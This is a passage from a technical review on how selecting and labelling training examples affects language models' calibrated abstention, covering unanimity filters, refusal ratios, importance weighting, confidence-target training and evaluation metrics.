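A weakness of the design is that the developer needs a rough idea of the curve before choosing the questions. In one of Atkinson and Woods' examples, the best points for a slope of 0.5 are less than 6% efficient if the true slope is 2, because p is almost exactly 0 or 1 at those points. Spreading the questions over a range of success rates is safer.

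The percentages also change when the curve depends on more than one signal. Two questions with p = 0.5 can then have different signals, and labels for both help show how the boundary is tilted. In one of Atkinson and Woods' examples with two signals, the best design puts 59% of the labels at p = 0.5 and the rest at about 0.12 and 0.88. In two others, the best design puts none at 0.5. Because a language model has thousands of signals, the general advice to choose questions on both sides of the boundary is more reliable than any exact pair of success rates.

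### What a unanimity filter teaches

The model learns how likely it is to be right from the mixture of labels, as it does from mixed targets of answers and refusals. Filtering out the mixed results to clean up the data removes that information.

Take the filter that keeps a question only if ten sampled answers are all right or all wrong. A question with success rate p passes as "known" with probability p¹⁰ and as "unknown" with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. Among those that pass, the odds of "known" are

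(p/(1 − p))¹⁰

so the filter multiplies the log-odds by ten. At p = 0.6, the odds of a right answer are 1.5 to 1, but after filtering the odds of "known" are about 58 to 1. Questions that the model gets right 60% of the time therefore appear in the training set as 98% known.

The filter doesn't move the point where p = 0.5, so decisions at that threshold can still be good, which is consistent with R-Tuning-01 scoring slightly better than R-Tuning on measures that only count decisions. But the slope is ten times too steep. A fully trained model's confidence would be 90% on a question with a success rate of 0.55, so a developer who set a confidence threshold of 0.9 would release answers to such questions even though nearly half of them are wrong.

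Real fine-tuning probably produces a milder distortion than this theoretical prediction. Only about one in 160 questions with p = 0.6 passes the filter, so the model would mostly have to extrapolate from clear-cut questions. A few epochs of training may also be too few to fit a very steep curve.

GeoDe reaches a similar result in a different way. Its labels depend only on which side of the probe's plane a question is on, so a question for which the probe estimates a 70% chance of success always gets an answer as its target. The labels contain no information about how quickly the model's chance of being right changes near the plane.

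### Changing the ratio of answers to refusals

CRaFT and GRAIT train on four refusals for every answer. Suppose known and unknown questions are equally common in the original data, each label comes from one sampled answer, and the developer reaches the four-to-one ratio by dropping answer examples at random. This divides the odds of "known" by four for every kind of question. For a question the model gets right 70% of the time (p = 0.7), the odds fall from 2.33 to 0.58, which are the original odds for a question it gets right 37% of the time.

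Here the threshold moves without changing the slope. The trained model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the true odds of success are 4 to 1, a success rate of 0.8. A developer who thinks the threshold is 0.5 has in effect raised it to 0.8.

The next table shows what share of the training targets are answers for questions at each success rate. It also includes two labelling rules from earlier sections, Absolute (known if at least one of ten answers is right) and the rule in Cheng and colleagues (known only if all ten are right). With enough training, the model would answer with these probabilities if it could recognize each question's success rate.

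| Success rate | One example per sampled answer | Unanimous questions only | Four refusals per answer | Known if any of ten is right | Known only if all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | Under 0.1% | 3% | 65% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 30% | Under 0.1% | 10% | 97% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 20% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% | 27% | Over 99.9% | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 70% | Over 99.9% | 37% | Over 99.9% | 3% |
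| 0.9 | 90% | Over 99.9% | 69% | Over 99.9% | 35% |

Only the first scheme, which is Yang and colleagues' Multisample, preserves the success rate.

The shift is larger if most questions were known to begin with. LLaMA3-8B-Instruct gets about two-thirds of MMLU right, so going from two answers per refusal to four refusals per answer would divide the odds by eight and move the implied threshold to 0.89. As this predicts, the model trained with CRaFT declined far more MMLU questions than the one trained with standard relabelling. But CRaFT didn't choose its examples at random, so the ratio may not be the only reason.

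The best direct evidence on ratios comes from a test in which An and colleagues varied the share of answer examples. Right and wrong answers both rose with that share, strongly on TriviaQA and SciQ but less on Natural Questions and SimpleQA. A shift in the threshold could explain part of this difference, since it only changes decisions on questions between the old and new thresholds. The models originally got less than 7% of SimpleQA right, so few of its questions would be in that range. An and colleagues didn't measure confidence, so their test confirms the direction of the shift but not its size.

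### Selecting by question or by result

Selecting examples by result distorts the model's confidence, but selecting them by question does not. If a developer keeps every question about the Olympics and drops every question about chemistry, the training data still has the true proportion of right answers for the Olympics. The D-optimal design also selects by question. The unanimity filter selects by result, which changes the proportion of right answers in the data.

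A developer can still use sampled answers to choose questions, as long as the labels come from fresh samples. If a question with p = 0.6 gets ten right answers in the first round by luck, a new answer has only a 60% chance of being right.

Fresh labels don't fully remove the bias, because the model may not be able to distinguish questions with different success rates. Suppose half the questions in a group have a success rate of 0.9 and half have 0.3, and their activations look alike. The right confidence for the group is 60%. But the questions that pass the unanimity filter come mostly from the easier half, so the group appears 93% known with the original labels and 86% known with fresh ones.

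### Correcting the bias with weights

A standard correction weights each selected example by one divided by its probability of selection. Suppose a pool has 900 clear-cut questions and 100 near the boundary, and the developer includes each clear-cut question with a probability of 10% and each boundary question with a probability of 50%. The resulting set has about 90 clear-cut questions and 50 boundary questions. Weighting the clear-cut questions by 10 and the boundary questions by 2 restores the original balance of 900 to 100.

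Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, adapt this to a learner that picks examples one at a time and never picks the same one twice. The m-th of M examples from a pool of N gets the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1)

where qₘ is the probability with which the learner picked it at that step. If every remaining example was equally likely, all the weights are 1. They prove that the weighted average loss is then an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole population, as long as every example had some chance of selection.

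Reweighting works only if every example has some chance of being selected, so it can't correct for the unanimity filter, which always rejects a question with seven right answers and three wrong ones. Farquhar and colleagues suggest selecting at random some of the time, which gives every example a chance. A changed ratio of answers to refusals is easy to correct, either by giving each answer example four times the weight of a refusal or by adding log 4 to the trained model's log-odds of answering.

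*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that weights add variance, because a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the result. In the example above, the 140 weighted questions carry about as much information as 109 unweighted ones.

Correcting for how examples were selected may not help in training. For linear regression, Farquhar and colleagues found that the correction gave a better model. For neural networks with about 80,000 parameters, trained to recognize images of digits and clothing, it made no difference or made results slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that cancel. Active learning picks unusually hard examples, which makes the training loss look too high, while overfitting makes it look too low. The correction removes only the first bias, so nothing offsets the second.

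A fine-tuned language model is more like the neural network than the linear regression, so a developer shouldn't assume that weights will improve abstention training. Using them in testing is better supported, because overfitting isn't a concern there.

### Training on a confidence instead of a refusal

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the estimated success rate itself instead of converting it to a yes-or-no label. A developer can use the squared error (ĉ − c)² as the loss, where ĉ is the model's confidence and c is the estimated success rate. For a group of questions that look alike to the model, this loss is lowest when ĉ equals the average of their estimated success rates. Errors from estimating each rate with too few samples then tend to cancel out, whereas a cutoff turns some of them into wrong labels.

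EliCal works this way. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* describes two stages:

1. On more than 560,000 questions, the model learns to predict how often its sampled answers agree with its greedy answer. This needs no reference answers.
2. On 1,000 questions, it learns to predict the share of its sampled answers that are right.

A small set of added weights produces the confidence score before the model answers. The original weights stay fixed, so the answers don't change.

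The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five datasets that also supplied training questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups questions by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, so lower is better.

| Method | Questions with correctness labels | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
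| First stage only | 0 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| EliCal | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| Second stage only | 560,000 | 0.86 | Not given as a number |
| Thermometer, which rescales token probabilities | Not stated | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The paper reports that EliCal's AUROC is about 98% of what full labelling achieves. Because guessing scores 0.5, it is fairer to say that EliCal achieves about 95% of full labelling's improvement over guessing, which is still impressive for 1,000 labelled questions. The result was weaker for Llama3-8B-Instruct, where EliCal scored 0.80 and measuring agreement among the model's answers scored 0.77, although measuring agreement requires 20 extra answers to every new question.

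Any measure of agreement assigns high confidence to consistent misconceptions, so the first stage teaches the model to be confident in them. The correctness labels in the second stage seem to correct much of this. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require combining several facts, AUROC was only 0.54 after the first stage and 0.82 after the second.

More precise targets made little difference to EliCal's final AUROC, which was the same to two decimal places with two sampled answers per question in the first stage as with 20.

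Thermometer's scores show that a low ECE doesn't guarantee that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right on 36% of questions and always states 36% confidence has a perfect ECE, even though its confidence is the same for every answer. Thermometer came close to this because it lowered confidence across all questions until it roughly matched average accuracy.

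EliCal's 1,000 labelled questions were a random sample. The design theory suggests that choosing questions on both sides of the boundary might work as well with fewer labels, but the paper didn't compare selection methods.

### Checking answers after the model gives them

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and train a separate component to decide which answers to release. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) built such a selector for Qwen3-14B in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* The model answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions four times, and the selector learned to predict whether each answer was right. Each answer has its own yes-or-no label, so a question that the model gets right half the time contributes right and wrong answers in about equal numbers. The labels therefore preserve the model's success rate on the question.

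They then adjusted the selector's confidence on 500 other questions using

p̂ = σ(αz + β)

where z is the selector's raw score in log-odds. The two fitted numbers, α and β, change the slope and the location of the confidence curve. In principle, this step can therefore undo both the tenfold slope from a unanimity filter and the shift from a four-to-one ratio, provided that the questions used for fitting are an unfiltered sample. The system released an answer only if p̂ was above τ.

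The comparison was a filter that used the original model's estimate of whether its answer was right, adjusted in the same way. The figures are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The payoff is per question, and always abstaining scores 0.

| Dataset and method | Coverage | Selective risk | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, original filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA, selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
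| NQ-Open, original filter | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
| NQ-Open, selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, nearly all of the extra coverage came from the higher threshold, where the original filter released two of 2,000 answers and the selector released 21%. At a threshold of 0.65, the two had almost the same coverage, but 16% of the selector's released answers were wrong, compared with 23% of the original filter's.

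On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, always abstaining would have been better than either method. The selector ranked the answers better than the original filter, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.65, but its confidence was too high. Answers released at a threshold of 0.65 were right only 54% of the time, and those released at 0.85 only 66%. Terven and colleagues had adjusted the selector's confidence using TriviaQA and did not refit the adjustment on NQ-Open.

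Strict grading explains part of this failure. The test required an exact match with a reference answer, and a partial human review found valid answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting those grades raised the selector's payoff on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is within the margin of error of zero.

### Why the threshold may belong outside the model

If a model's confidence score is accurate, a developer can apply any threshold after training. Kalai and colleagues propose instead stating the threshold in the prompt and letting the model apply it. Moon tested this on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

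The models responded to the wording of the prompt but not to the threshold it stated. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Even when Moon gave the models the probability that a candidate answer was right, their decisions barely depended on whether it was above or below the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.04.

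Training helped only partly. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B on examples whose correct reply depended on the stated threshold, but the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it hadn't seen. A version trained at four thresholds instead of two answered less often as the threshold rose but still failed the test Moon set in advance. Larger models may do better. Moon notes that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' test abstained more at higher thresholds, although at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored lower than they would have by always abstaining.

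An external threshold is also limited because it needs labelled questions that resemble the ones users will ask. Moon adjusted confidence on TriviaQA and applied the adjustment to PopQA, a set of questions about both obscure and famous subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, this did worse than the simple "I abstain" line. Terven and colleagues had the same problem with NQ-Open.

### What F1 scores leave out

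The usual scores in this literature can't show most of these distortions. GeoDe's reliability score, for instance, combines F1 scores based on labeling each test question "known" if the original model answered it correctly and "unknown" if it didn't. A question with a success rate of 0.5 could have received either label.

These scores also weight all mistakes of the same type equally. Suppose one model needlessly declines ten "known" questions with success rates of 0.55, and another declines ten with success rates of 0.99. If everything else is the same, both have the same F1, but at τ = 0.5 the first loses 0.5 points and the second loses 4.9. F1 also counts only decisions, so it would be the same for a model with accurate confidence and one whose confidence is ten times too steep.

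F1 also depends on how common each class is. A model that always declines gets an F1 for refusal of 0.46 if 30% of the questions are unknown and 0.82 if 70% are. With a stricter cutoff for "known", more questions count as unknown, which tends to raise F1 for refusal, as it did for Cheng and colleagues. Their F1 for answering didn't measure whether the answers were right.

*Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) proposes the Refusal Index, which estimates how strongly a model's tendency to refuse correlates with its chance of being wrong. Two models with the same index can refuse at very different rates, so the index measures how well a model chooses which questions to refuse, separately from how often it refuses. But because the index is a single number for all questions, it can't show whether the poor decisions are near the boundary or far from it.

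A study can also report the payoff at several thresholds. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) did this with published results for eight older models on SimpleQA. OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first at a threshold of 0.5 but fifth at 0.67, where the two models that declined most often ranked first and second. At both thresholds, always abstaining would have scored higher than any of the eight models.

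### Results by success rate

To see how example selection affects calibration near the boundary, a researcher would have to break the results down by the model's success rate on each question. No published comparison of clear-cut and near-boundary abstention examples seems to do this. Gekhman and colleagues reported accuracy for each SliCK category, but their models always had to answer. REIN's check against 64 sampled answers only separated questions where none of the samples was right from the rest.

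*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) comes closer, although it didn't train the models to abstain. It estimated the difficulty of each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the model's average accuracy over repeated runs, then modelled how abstention depends on difficulty and confidence. When an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model had to answer every question, it got 65.8% right. When it could abstain, it answered 56.2% of the questions and got 73.1% of those right. If it was equally accurate on those same questions when it had to answer, it got about 56% of the others right. Declining those others was therefore better, on average, only if τ was above 0.56.

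A fuller test of example selection could have four steps:

1. Estimate each test question's success rate from many sampled answers by the original model.
2. Train one copy of the model on each set of examples.
3. Sort the questions into ranges of success rate, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
4. For each range, report the share answered, the share of those answers that are right, and the average confidence.

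The theory predicts that after training on unanimous questions, the share of questions the model answers will jump from near 0 to near 1 around a success rate of 0.5. After training with four refusals per answer, the share should rise more gradually and reach one half at a success rate of about 0.8. Training on the success rates themselves should bring confidence close to the success rate in every range.

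Even a well-calibrated model's stated confidence will differ somewhat from its success rate when questions are grouped by success rate. If the model can't tell questions it answers correctly 20% of the time from those it answers correctly 80% of the time, and both are equally common, it should state 50% confidence for all of them. This is calibrated, since half of the answers are right, but the model looks overconfident on the harder questions and underconfident on the easier ones. The researcher should therefore also group the questions by stated confidence, as ECE does. If confidence is wrong in both groupings, this indicates poor calibration. If it is wrong only when questions are grouped by success rate, this indicates that the model lacks the information to tell which questions it is likely to get right.

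The middle ranges may contain few questions. With 25 questions in a range, the standard error on the share answered can be as high as 10 percentage points, and it takes 100 questions to halve that. A researcher can include extra questions from the middle without distorting the results for any single range, and then use importance weights when calculating totals for the whole test.
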